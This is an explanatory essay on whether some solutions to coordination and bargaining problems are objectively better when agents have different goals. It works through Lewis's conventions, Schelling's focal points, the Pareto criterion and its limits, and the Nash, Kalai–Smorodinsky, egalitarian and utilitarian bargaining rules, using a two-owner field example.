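# Whether some solutions to coordination problems are objectively better when agents have different goals

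## What could make one solution to a coordination problem better than another?

In a coordination problem, each agent's best act depends on what the others do, and more than one stable joint arrangement is possible. Drivers who must all keep to one side of the road face such a problem, as do traders who need a common currency. Economists and philosophers have used game theory to study these problems since the 1950s, often asking how people manage to settle on any arrangement at all. Another question is whether some arrangements are better than others regardless of whose goals one adopts. This is easy to answer when everyone wants the same thing. When agents want different things, each can call whatever suits them "best", and the question involves both the mathematics of bargaining and the old dispute over whether there are moral truths.

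### From driving lanes to rival restaurants

The philosopher David Lewis began *Convention* (1969) with eleven examples of coordination problems. In one, two people want to meet and hardly care where. Two rowers need a common rhythm, and almost any rhythm will do. Drivers on a winding two-lane road can all keep left or all keep right. Campers looking for firewood should each walk in a different direction, so coordinating does not always mean doing the same thing.

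Each example has several equilibria. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only their own choice. For example, if everyone else drives on the left, you do best to drive on the left too. The economist Roger Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that game theorists rely heavily on this idea because people could not all believe a prediction that was not an equilibrium. At least one of them, believing it, would do something else. This argument is powerful when there is only one equilibrium, but when there are several, it rules out only the other outcomes and doesn't show which equilibrium to predict.

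Lewis varied the meeting example to show how preferences over the equilibria can differ. The numbers below measure roughly how much each person wants each outcome, with the first person's number listed first. If the two people miss each other, each gets between 0 and 0.5.

| What the two care about | Meet at place 1 | Meet at place 2 | Meet at place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only meeting | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
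| Meeting, with the same favourite place | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.2, 1.2 | 1, 1 |
| Meeting, with different favourites | 1.5, 1 | 1.2, 1.2 | 1, 1.5 |

When both agents favour place 1, place 3 is still an equilibrium. It is the worst place to meet, but both prefer it to not meeting, so each will go there if they expect the other to. When their favourites differ, no place is best for both.

A bad equilibrium can be much worse than an inconvenient meeting place. In a game Myerson describes, two people each choose to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 50, and if both are aggressive, each gets 20. If only one is friendly, that person gets 0 and the aggressor gets 40. Mutual friendliness and mutual aggression are both equilibria. Myerson imagines two islands with the same resources and equally rational inhabitants, one accustomed to the good equilibrium and the other to the bad. Anyone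 on the bad island who is friendly while the others stay aggressive drops from 20 to 0. Moving to the good equilibrium requires a change in what everybody expects. The move would be a Pareto improvement, meaning that it would be better for at least one agent and worse for none, each judging by their own goals.

Suppose two people want to dine together, but A prefers Luigi's and B prefers Fabio's. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), A gets 2 and B gets 1 if they both go to Luigi's, the payoffs are reversed if they both go to Fabio's, and neither gets anything if they go to different places. Luce and Raiffa made this game famous in 1957 as the Battle of the Sexes. A plainer name is "conflictual coordination game", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* credits to Diana Richards.

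Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, but each favours one diner. In a third equilibrium, which treats them equally, each independently picks at random and goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They then meet at Luigi's with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, meet at Fabio's with the same probability, and eat alone with probability 5/9. Each has an expected payoff of 2/9 × 2 + 2/9 × 1 = 2/3, which is less than the 1 a diner gets from meeting at the other's favourite. They do far better if they both watch one coin toss and let it decide the restaurant, because they then always meet and each has an expected payoff of 3/2.

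So the shared coin is a Pareto improvement on separate randomising. Neither the coin nor always going to Luigi's is a Pareto improvement on the other, because switching from the coin to Luigi's would raise A's payoff to 2 but lower B's from 3/2 to 1. Both lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements that allow no further Pareto improvement. Reaching the frontier is in everyone's interest, but moving along it helps one diner at the other's expense.

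Lewis deliberately excluded sharp conflict by keeping the term "coordination problem" for situations where common interest predominates, so that the differences between the agents' payoffs in any one outcome are small compared with some of the differences between outcomes. A wider usage drops that restriction, and an inquiry into agents with different goals has to drop it too. Myerson's model of ownership illustrates the conflict this allows. Two people stand near an asset worth 99 to whoever takes it, and if both claim it, each loses 1 in the fight. In one equilibrium the first person claims and the second defers, and in another the roles are reversed. Both want to avoid the fight, but they mainly care which equilibrium they are in.

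### Conventions and focal points

People often end up in one equilibrium rather than another because they carry on with what they did before. A convention, in Lewis's sense, is a regularity that people follow because others do, where another regularity would have served. It doesn't require anyone to have agreed to it. Lewis's first definition requires that everyone conforms, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do. A later version adds that all this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on) and that people would have wanted to follow some rival regularity if the others had been following it. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes this account as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

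Lewis gives an example from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to cut out after three minutes. By convention, the original caller rang back while the other person waited. A rule that the older person rang back, or the one whose name came first in the alphabet, would also have worked, though slightly less well, because the original caller might still remember the number. Lewis concludes that alternative equilibria need not be equally good, only good enough that everyone will do their part if the others do. A practice can therefore be a convention even if a better one was available.

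Later philosophers have loosened the idea further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cailin O'Connor proposes that arbitrariness comes in degrees, depending on how likely a solution was to emerge, so almost everything is at least slightly conventional. If she is right, a practice can be partly a convention and partly the right answer, so asking which of the two it is would be a poor question.

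People often manage to coordinate on a new problem even though they have no precedent to follow. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), considered a couple who lose each other in a department store without having arranged where to meet. Neither can simply predict where the other will go, because each is going wherever they predict the other will go. Instead, each tries to think of a place so obvious that the other will be sure that both find it obvious. Schelling called such a place a focal point, meaning an option that agents choose because each expects the others to find it the obvious one.

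Schelling tested the idea by asking people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. As he recalled in Aaron Steelman's interview *Thomas Schelling* (2005), many of those he asked in the 1950s were students at Yale, and a large share chose the clock at the information desk in Grand Central Station. New England's men's and women's colleges were mostly separate then, so couples met in New York, and the trains all ran to Grand Central. Students he asked later almost never gave that answer. Their habits were different, but the city had not gained a meeting place that was better in any way that mattered to the puzzle.

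Lewis said that the option that stands out need not be uniquely good and could even be uniquely bad, provided that people notice it and expect each other to notice it. Agreement on a focal point is therefore weak evidence of merit. That matters because Schelling thought focal points also affect open negotiation, where people can talk freely but still need something to bring their expectations together. Shared ideas of justice can do that. In the ownership game, if both people think that the asset belongs to the first, the second loses by claiming it, and Myerson observes that even thoroughly selfish people will then follow that idea of justice. They would follow the opposite idea just as readily if they shared it.

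People can also create a focal point on purpose. *The Prototypical Negotiation Game*, a forum post, describes two friends arranging to meet in New York. One texts that their phone is dying, names the Central Park zoo, and switches the phone off. The other can then only go to the zoo or miss the meeting. The zoo becomes the solution because one friend prevented any further discussion, whether or not it is a better place to meet.

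### Disagreement about how to decide

If the diners decide to use a procedure to pick a restaurant, they may still disagree about which one, because procedures have winners and losers too. B may prefer a coin toss, while A may say that whoever made the booking should choose. *The Coordination Frontier* (2021), a post by Raemon for the online community that calls itself rationalist, starts from the problem that people disagree about what to do, then about how to decide, and sometimes about how to decide how to decide.

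Thinking more about coordination does not reliably improve it. People who have never thought about it may fall back on shouting or a charismatic leader. Those who have thought about it a great deal can develop careful but incompatible principles of cooperation, then spend years arguing over whose principles should govern the argument. Raemon admits to having started the post out of annoyance with about six people, so it describes a small circle and is not a survey. A follow-up two years later reported that the people who used to clash had mostly stopped by having less to do with each other.

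Raemon is still cautiously optimistic, writing that there are no purely right or wrong answers but there are "righter and wronger answers", because a given goal limits which ways of coordinating are suitable. For particular agents with particular goals and limited time, the range of best answers may be fairly narrow. Raemon also distinguishes the best methods currently known from the best that are possible in theory. Money and a norm against lying both had to be invented, so people could be arguing over two methods when a third that nobody has thought of yet would suit both sides.

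### A field with two owners

This example illustrates what "righter" might mean. Two owners, A and B, must agree on a plan for a field. The table gives each plan's value to each owner.

| Plan | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 12 | 0 |
| Managed wetland | 4 | 6 |
| Fenced reserve | 0 | 6 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

They may also split the years, using the field as an orchard for a share *p* of the time and as a wetland for the rest. A then gets 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 8*p*, and B gets 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 6*p*.

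The last line of the table gives the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if they reach no agreement. Both owners get nothing, so both have a reason to settle, but they prefer different agreements because every increase in *p* helps A and hurts B. This makes the field a bargaining problem, which consists of a set of possible agreements that the agents rank differently and the outcome if they fail to agree. Richard Braithwaite used a bargaining problem in a 1954 lecture to defend a particular fair division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* credits him as the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to a problem of ethics. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement for every bargaining problem, and theorists have proposed several that conflict.

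If the plan changes from all wetland to all orchard, A gains 8 and B loses 6. Concluding from this that the orchard is better overall requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one agent's gain is larger or smaller than another's. The table only shows how strongly each agent wants each plan compared with the other plans. If all of B's numbers were multiplied by ten, they would represent exactly the same preferences, but the wetland would then have a higher total than the orchard. Adding the columns together therefore requires a reason to think that a unit in one is worth a unit in the other.

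### Four senses of "righter"

Calling one plan for the field righter than another could mean that every party prefers it, or at least that one party does and none is worse off by its own standards. This definition accepts the owners' preferences as they are and doesn't require comparing A's gains with B's. People can still make mistakes under it, since they can overlook an arrangement they would all prefer, as the diners do if they randomise separately and never think of tossing a coin. But it can't rank two splits of the years when A gains only if B loses. The ranking of plans also depends on who counts as a party. In one of Lewis's examples, a few firms want to keep their prices in step but dare not say so, because an explicit agreement would be an illegal conspiracy. They can all benefit by quietly following one firm's lead, but their customers, who have no say in the arrangement, may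 see it differently.

Those firms' answer is also good in another sense: it is better at achieving a stated goal, whatever the merit of that goal. We can call this goal-relative rightness, and most of what Raemon says fits this sense. For the field, *p* = 0 is right if the goal is as many years of wetland as possible, and *p* = 1 is right if the goal is as much fruit as possible. Anyone can check such claims, even if they think the goal is foolish. But this doesn't settle the problem for A and B, because each already has a goal and somebody still has to say which goal their joint plan should serve.

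A more ambitious claim is that all suitably placed agents would converge on the plan. Raemon comes close to this claim by asking what a group of fully informed agents would do if they were perfectly skilled at communicating and making decisions. The significance of their agreement depends on what "suitably placed" includes. Schelling's Yale students converged on Grand Central because they had been catching the same trains. It would be more striking if agents with very different histories and goals arrived at the same plan once they had the facts and reasoned well. If they must first share a culture or a sense of fairness, their agreement may be due more to what they share than to the plan itself. They might also agree only on a range of acceptable plans, and not on which one to choose.

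Finally, the speaker might mean that the plan is morally correct whatever any person or group thinks or wants. Philosophers call truths of this kind stance-independent. Moral realism, as the term applies to this debate, is the view that some moral claims are stance-independently true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert Harman held instead that moral truths come from social conventions, and that a moral statement is true only relative to the conventions of some society.

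A claim can be true for everyone without being stance-independent. The encyclopedia's example is home ownership. My society's conventions may be what makes a house mine, yet it can be true for people anywhere that I own it. That truth still depends on what people think and do, because it would not hold without the conventions. A realist about the field claims something stronger. If morality in this sense requires that the wetland stay, it does so even though A would rather have fruit, and it would still do so if B came to favour the orchard and every neighbour approved. Philosophers disagree about whether anything we learn about successful cooperation could amount to a moral fact of that kind.

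## Which solutions are worse whatever the agents want?

Changing the field from a fenced reserve to a managed wetland raises A's payoff from 0 to 4 and leaves B's at 6. The managed wetland is a better plan whether or not A's fruit matters more than B's wetland, because neither owner's goals give a reason to prefer the reserve. This judgement applies the Pareto criterion, under which one arrangement is better than another if moving to it would make at least one party better off and no one worse off. The criterion is the strongest basis for calling some solutions objectively worse, because applying it doesn't require favouring any party's goals.

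In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins attacked the older practice of adding up different people's happiness. The Pareto criterion survived his attack because it doesn't require comparing one person's happiness with another's, according to Econlib, an online library of economics.

The criterion has a weak version, which applies only when everybody strictly prefers the change, and a strong version, which requires only that one person prefers it and nobody objects. B is indifferent between the wetland and the reserve, so the wetland ranks higher only under the strong version. The difference matters little here, because both would strictly prefer the change if A paid B a trivial sum to drop the reserve.

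Another test is the disagreement point, which is what each party would get without an agreement. No party has reason to accept less than that. All three plans for the field pass, though the orchard only just does, because it gives B the same 0 that B would get anyway. If spraying the orchard also killed bees that B valued at 1, B would do better without an agreement.

Neither test ranks the wetland against the orchard, or against any way of splitting the years between them. The tests also don't rank the reserve below every plan on the Pareto frontier. The reserve is worse than the wetland, but not worse than the orchard or any split that includes orchard years, because B prefers the reserve to those.

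### Better outcomes that don't last

An arrangement can pass both tests and still collapse because each party gains by departing from it. Suppose A and B each own land next to the field. Every year, each can clear a ditch that protects the other's land from flooding. Clearing the ditch lowers one's own payoff by 1 and raises the neighbour's by 2. A's payoff comes first.

| | B clears | B stays home |
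|---|---|---|
| A clears | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A stays home | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by staying home, and B is in the same position. If they face the choice only once, they both stay home and get 0, though both would prefer to clear the ditches and get 1. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) gives climate change as an example of the same conflict between individual and common interests. Each country contributes only a little to the problem, so each is tempted to wait for others to cut their emissions. On Myerson's bad island, people would become friendly if they expected everyone else to be friendly. Trust isn't enough here, because an owner who is certain that the other will clear the ditch still gains by staying home.

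Repetition can change this. Suppose both owners clear the ditches until one skips a year, after which neither ever clears again. The owner who skips gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year. How much those later losses matter depends on the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. If it is 1/2, the losses are worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, which exactly cancels the gain. Less patient owners, whose discount factor is below 1/2, will skip. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. Below 1/2, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect every time, and at 1/2 many others appear.

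The folk theorem generalises this result. Each player has a floor, the lowest payoff the others can hold them to when the player responds as well as possible. In the ditch game it is 0, since an owner can always stay home. According to the theorem, if players are patient enough and the game has no end, they can sustain any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives everyone more than their floor. They follow an agreed pattern, and if someone departs from it, the others hold that person to their floor long enough to wipe out the gain.

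Punishing someone can leave the punisher worse off, so punishers also need a reason to do it. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for two players, any departure, including one from the punishment itself, triggers a fixed number of rounds in which each player limits the other's payoff as much as possible. For three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin add a condition that makes it possible to reward those who carried out a punishment.

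Patient owners can sustain a wide range of outcomes. They could clear both ditches every year and get 1 each. They could also clear them only one year in ten and average 0.1 each, which is far worse for both. Or B could clear every year while A clears only three years in five. A would then average 1.4 and B 0.2, and B would still accept this because the alternative is 0.

*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends the theorem to players who can't see exactly what the others did, only a public result that depends partly on chance, as when a field floods after heavy rain. Its main condition is that one player's departure must change the odds of the possible results differently from another's, so that the result helps to identify who departed.

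A known final year undermines cooperation. Nobody has reason to clear a ditch in that year, so the threat of retaliation is empty the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Fudenberg and Maskin note that people nevertheless seem to cooperate in long games with a fixed end. Cooperating could be rational if each player suspects that the other might be slightly irrational. But by varying the kind of irrationality that players suspect, while keeping its probability as small as they like, Fudenberg and Maskin can produce the whole range of outcomes found in the endless game.

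Requiring stability rules out many outcomes when agents meet once or care little about the future. When patient agents will keep meeting, it allows almost any outcome that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself whatever the others do, including outcomes that all of them dislike.

### When goals are strictly opposed

Suppose owner A's payoff is the number of trees on the field and owner B's is minus that number. Any change that helps one owner then hurts the other by the same amount, so every arrangement is on the Pareto frontier, and the Pareto criterion can't rank any two numbers of trees. No agreement could give both owners more than they would get without one.

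This limits where the criterion is useful but doesn't show that it gives wrong answers. The limit also applies only when the owners' preferences are completely opposed. If both owners dislike paying lawyers, they would both prefer to reach the same number of trees without a lawsuit. Even owners who rank every number of trees in opposite orders may agree about risk. If a court is equally likely to order no trees or a hundred, and both owners fear total defeat more than they hope for total victory, both would rather settle on fifty.

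### Two duellists who both expect to win

Agreement can also come from a mistake. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who plan to fight a duel, though either can back out. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so he wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. If both thought the odds were even, each would expect 1/2 − 5/2 = −2 from the duel, and neither would fight. But each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win, so both prefer the duel and the Pareto criterion ranks it above no duel, even though they cannot both be right about their chances.

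The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity, meaning that people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. His *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) describes a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end their old way of life. The rest want to keep their way of life and expect the bridge only to make it a little more convenient. An international organisation is willing to pay for the bridge once everyone agrees. Mongin argues that the organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to build, because a preference alone gives an outsider no reason to rank one option above another, and these people's reasons conflict. He doesn't conclude that the bridge should stay unbuilt, just as Gilboa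 and colleagues don't conclude that the duel should be forbidden.

One remedy, used by Gilboa and colleagues, is to apply the criterion only to choices where everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. This also avoids a problem for an observer who must follow every unanimous preference and hold consistent probabilities and values. Earlier theorems showed that, under certain technical conditions, when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, such an observer must either copy one person's beliefs or values or fail to meet the requirements. With the restriction, the observer can use weighted sums of everyone's beliefs and of everyone's values.

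Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different condition. Everyone must prefer the option, and a single set of beliefs must be able to justify all of their preferences. They reason that tastes can't be wrong but beliefs can. Someone who likes apples can sensibly trade with someone who likes pears, but two people who bet against each other because their beliefs conflict can't both be right. The duel fails this condition because no single estimate gives both men a chance above 5/6.

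*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses the opposite restriction, proposed by Danan and colleagues, under which unanimity counts when people's tastes over the relevant outcomes agree. This restriction is less useful for agents with different goals.

Even shared beliefs can mislead when people have private information. In another of Mongin's examples, an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it secretly and put it back. Anyone who draws white will think that the other person probably drew black, and so that the number of white balls drawn is probably one. If both say that this number is probably odd, an observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is two. They would both change their minds if they heard each other's answer. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that the 2004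 restriction can commit society to a preference that everyone would drop after pooling what they know.

These examples mostly concern forecasts. The table for the field lists what each owner will actually get, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the Pareto criterion is arguably more plausible without uncertainty. Mongin thought that spurious unanimity could occur even then. But if A and B want the wetland for different reasons, and each is right about what it will bring them, it's hard to see why their different reasons should count against it. Agents with different goals often cooperate because one arrangement serves several purposes.

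### Sen's conflict between unanimity and liberty

The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that the Pareto criterion can conflict with a very modest principle of liberty, even when everyone knows exactly what will happen. In his example, two men called Lewd and Prude disagree about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

| | Lewd's ranking | Prude's ranking |
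|---|---|---|
| Best | Prude reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Middle | Lewd reads it | Prude reads it |
| Worst | Nobody reads it | Lewd reads it |

Lewd most wants Prude to read the book. Prude would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Suppose each man has the final say over what he reads.

1. Between "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it", the choice is Lewd's. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks higher.
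2. Between "Prude reads it" and "nobody reads it", the choice is Prude's. He prefers not to, so "nobody reads it" ranks higher.
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the Pareto criterion ranks "Prude reads it" higher.

The rankings form a circle, so whichever option you choose, another one ranks above it. Sen proved that no rule can handle every possible set of preferences, follow unanimous preferences, and give at least two people each the final say over a pair of options without sometimes producing such a circle.

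Some philosophers and economists blame the conflict on meddling. It would not arise if people cared only about their own reading, but liberty matters most when other people want to interfere. Other critics reject Sen's way of representing rights. A right to read a book might be just a freedom to act, with no implications for how society should rank the results.

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham argued that liberalism makes no general presumption in favour of free choice when one person's choices affect other people's welfare. Sen (1971) replied under the same title that this kind of liberalism adds nothing to the Pareto criterion. It would protect your freedom to read a book or wear a dress only as long as nobody objected, and would offer no defence of privacy or minority rights.

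The two men could also agree that Prude will read the book if Lewd leaves it alone. Both would prefer the result, and each would have used his liberty to get it. But somebody would have to check that Prude reads the book, which is the sort of interference that the liberty was meant to prevent.

Both men in Sen's example prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it". The example still gives anyone who values liberty for its own sake a reason to doubt that unanimous preference settles what should happen. Someone else could count it against liberty, since respecting liberty leaves both men with an outcome they like less. The Pareto criterion alone can't settle the disagreement between these two views, which is about whether anything other than preferences matters.

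### Preferences formed under oppression

People's preferences may also reflect how others have treated them. Suppose B grew up being told that people like B have no claim to land, and has learned to want nothing from the field, so every number in B's column is now 0. The orchard gives A 12 and the wetland gives A 4, so the orchard is a Pareto improvement on the wetland. The table no longer shows a conflict, although nobody has settled it. Philosophers call preferences that people have fitted to bad circumstances adaptive preferences.

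What people prefer can differ from what is good for them. Mongin gives the example of a smoker who prefers to go on smoking even though stopping would be better for him overall. A Pareto improvement therefore need not improve anyone's life. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), in a passage reproduced on the web page *Pareto principle*, the philosopher John Broome called the Pareto principle an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it connects individual preferences with the general good. He thought it should connect either preferences with what ought to come about or each individual's good with the general good.

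Mongin describes an alternative principle under which one option is better than another if it gives everyone more welfare. This would protect B, but someone would have to decide what is good for B without relying on what B wants. The Pareto criterion was attractive because it avoided such decisions. We could instead ask what B would want after learning that the land is as much B's as A's, which would still appeal to B's own standards. But people may disagree about whether a change in B's outlook removes an old pressure or creates a new goal, and overriding what oppressed people say they want can be another way of ignoring them.

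Oppression can also affect the disagreement point. Suppose A could seize the field and get 10, leaving B with 0. A would then reject any split that paid less than 10, so the field would have to be an orchard at least three-quarters of the time, and B could get at most 1.5. Both owners would accept that split rather than have no agreement, but only because A can take the field by force.

### A partial ranking

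If the parties understand what each arrangement will bring them, and we take their preferences at face value, then an arrangement that is worse than another for some of them and better for none is a mistake, unless something besides their preferences, perhaps a right, supports it.

The resulting ranking is transitive, so if one plan beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. But it leaves many pairs unranked, and we can't fill these gaps by calling the plans in each pair equally good. The orchard would then be equal to both the wetland and the reserve, which would make the wetland equal to the reserve, but we already know the wetland is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar rule that treats any lack of unanimity as a tie, and it has the same fault. Finding a better rule is difficult, as Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining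 individual rankings shows.

Adding parties usually makes the ranking less complete, because one person's objection is enough to block an improvement. If the parties include a neighbour who likes the reserve because its fence keeps dogs out, the wetland no longer ranks above the reserve. If A and B are the only parties, we can rule out the reserve and leaving the field unused, but every split from all wetland to all orchard remains. Choosing among these splits requires a principle beyond unanimity.

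## Does rationality pick out one way of sharing the gains?

Suppose A and B ask an arbitrator to choose among the remaining splits, and the arbitrator knows nothing about them except how strongly each owner wants each plan. Since 1950, economists and philosophers have proposed several rules the arbitrator could follow. Some have also argued that rational owners would arrive at one particular split by themselves. If any of these arguments works, that split is right in a sense both owners would have to accept, whatever their goals.

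Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, says a bargaining solution can be used to predict where rational bargainers will end up or to recommend a good compromise. These uses can conflict. If one owner is better at holding out, a prediction should account for that, but an arbitrator might think it irrelevant.

### Four rules for the field

Let *p* again be the orchard's share of the years, so A gets 4 + 8*p* and B gets 6 − 6*p*. If they reach no agreement (the disagreement point), each gets 0. A party's gain is its payoff minus what it would get at the disagreement point.

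In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash proposed the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains. For the field, the product is (4 + 8*p*)(6 − 6*p*) = 24 + 24*p* − 48*p*², which is largest when *p* = 1/4.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, defended a different rule, under which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could gain. A could gain at most 12 and B at most 6, so the arbitrator solves (4 + 8*p*)/12 = (6 − 6*p*)/6 and gets *p* = 2/5, which gives each owner 60 percent of their maximum gain.

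The egalitarian rule, which Ehud Kalai analysed in 1977, makes the gains themselves equal and as large as possible. Setting 4 + 8*p* equal to 6 − 6*p* gives *p* = 1/7. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the payoffs, which is 10 + 2*p*. This sum increases with the orchard's share, so the rule selects the orchard every year.

| Rule | What it does | Orchard's share | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
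| Nash | Maximises the product of the gains | 1/4 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equalises each gain as a fraction of its maximum | 2/5 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Egalitarian | Equalises the gains | 1/7 | 5.14 | 5.14 |
| Utilitarian | Maximises the sum of the payoffs | 1 | 12 | 0 |

All four answers are on the Pareto frontier. An egalitarian arbitrator would keep the wetland for six years in seven, and a utilitarian one would never have a wetland.

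### Why Nash's axioms leave one point

Nash did not simply find the product appealing. He began with conditions, or axioms, that he thought any solution should meet, and proved that only his rule meets them all. In the form that Kıbrıs gives them, they are:

1. *Pareto optimality.* The solution is on the Pareto frontier.
2. *Symmetry.* If the problem looks the same when the parties swap places, they get equal payoffs.
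3. *Scale invariance.* Changing the units or the zero point of one party's numbers doesn't change the agreement.
4. *Contraction independence.* If some agreements become impossible but the chosen one doesn't, it remains the solution.

The field illustrates the proof. Scale invariance lets us divide A's numbers by 6 and B's by 4.5, so that the split *p* = 1/4 is worth exactly 1 to each owner and the rescaled payoffs of every split add up to 2. We then enlarge the problem to allow any payoffs, from 0 upwards, that add up to 2 or less. This larger problem is the same for both owners, so by symmetry they must get equal payoffs, and by Pareto optimality they must get 1 each. Finally, we return to the real field by removing the agreements we added. The agreement worth 1 to each remains, so contraction independence makes it the solution. In the original units, A gets 6 and B gets 4.5.

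The proof works for other problems too, as long as the parties can mix agreements, for instance by lottery. We can rescale the payoffs so that the agreement with the largest product gives each party 1. No agreement's payoffs can then add up to more than 2. If they did, the parties could raise the product above its maximum of 1 by mixing a little of that agreement with the one worth 1 to each.

One of the imaginary agreements gives B a payoff of 9 in the original units. In the real field B can get at most 6, while A can still get as much as 12. Contraction independence treats B's lower maximum as irrelevant, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule takes it into account, giving the orchard 1/4 of the years in the larger problem and 2/5 in the real one.

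A planning law that limited the orchard to half the years would have a similar effect on A. Nash's rule would still give the orchard 1/4 of the years. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the orchard's share would fall from 2/5 to 1/4, because A's best prospect would drop from 12 to 8. B could welcome this, saying that A has less to give up. A could object that the law should make no difference, since neither rule would have given the orchard more than half the years anyway.

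Nash's rule is awkward too, because better options can make a party worse off. Suppose the planning law still applies and a charity offers A a payment worth 1 if the field stays a wetland every year. Permanent wetland now gives A 5 and B 6. Half orchard and half wetland still gives A 8 and B 3, and the owners can hold a lottery between the two. Whatever payoff B demands, A can now get at least as much as before. But Nash's rule cuts A's payoff from 6 to 5.5 and raises B's from 4.5 to 5.5. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule both gain, with A getting about 6.3 and B about 4.7.

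Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with monotonicity, an axiom that rules out this kind of loss, and proved that only one rule satisfies their four axioms. The egalitarian rule meets a stronger condition, because neither party ever loses when more agreements become possible. It also satisfies contraction independence, but it violates scale invariance. No rule can have all these advantages, because only Nash's rule satisfies his four axioms, and it violates monotonicity.

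Both uniqueness proofs are valid, so neither alone can show that rational people must accept its answer. Showing that would also require an argument that rationality demands one set of axioms and not the other.

### What the payoff numbers mean

Tripling all of B's numbers doesn't change the splits that Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule select. But it changes the orchard's share of the years from 1/7 to 7/13 under the egalitarian rule, and from all to none under the utilitarian rule.

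These changes go in opposite directions. An egalitarian who learns that B's units are worth three times as much will conclude that B was getting too large a share and plant more fruit trees. A utilitarian will conclude that the wetland produces more value than the orchard and plant none. So people who agree on how to compare the owners' gains can still disagree about what to plant.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes a split at the core of bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions treat the size of the utility numbers as meaningless, while the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions treat it as something real, such as how much a person would pay.

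An arbitrator could try to create a common scale by counting each person's worst outcome as 0 and best as 1. The field payoffs then add up to (4 + 8*p*)/12 + (6 − 6*p*)/6 = 4/3 − *p*/3. This is largest when *p* = 0, so the utilitarian rule now recommends permanent wetland instead of permanent orchard. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, Treutlein (2023) argues against choosing a compromise by rescaling and adding. Some methods of rescaling can leave an agent worse off than with no compromise.

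Scaling also mattered in Braithwaite's 1954 lecture about two musicians who disturb each other when they both play. In the version in Vanderschraaf's *Learning Bargaining Conventions* (2018), one musician gets her preferred arrangement only 1/14 of the time under Nash's rule. Under Braithwaite's rule, which equalises gains on a scale he constructed, she gets it 16/43 of the time, more than five times as often. Howard Raiffa also equalised gains but scaled them differently, and got a different answer.

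Nash's rule may compare people's gains implicitly, although it seems not to. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* quotes a standard textbook that says the rule avoids such comparisons, and then questions that claim. Rescaling the field example for Nash's proof treated 6 of A's units as equal to 4.5 of B's. On that scale, his solution gives the owners equal gains, and no other plan has a higher total. An arbitrator who follows Nash is therefore acting as if that exchange rate were correct. But the rate comes from the set of available agreements, not from evidence about how much the owners benefit, so it would be a poor measure of whose need is greater.

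The numbers also reflect people's attitudes to risk. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union and a candidate country negotiating a tariff *t* between 0 and 1, which the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. The Union's payoff is 1 − *t* and the candidate's is *t*, so Nash's rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the candidate becomes more cautious, so that its payoff is the square root of *t*, the tariff falls to 1/3, even though the candidate still prefers higher tariffs to lower ones and the agreement involves no gamble. This makes sense as a prediction, because someone who fears a breakdown is easier to pressure, but it is harder to defend as a recommendation, since being afraid of risk is not an obvious reason to deserve less.

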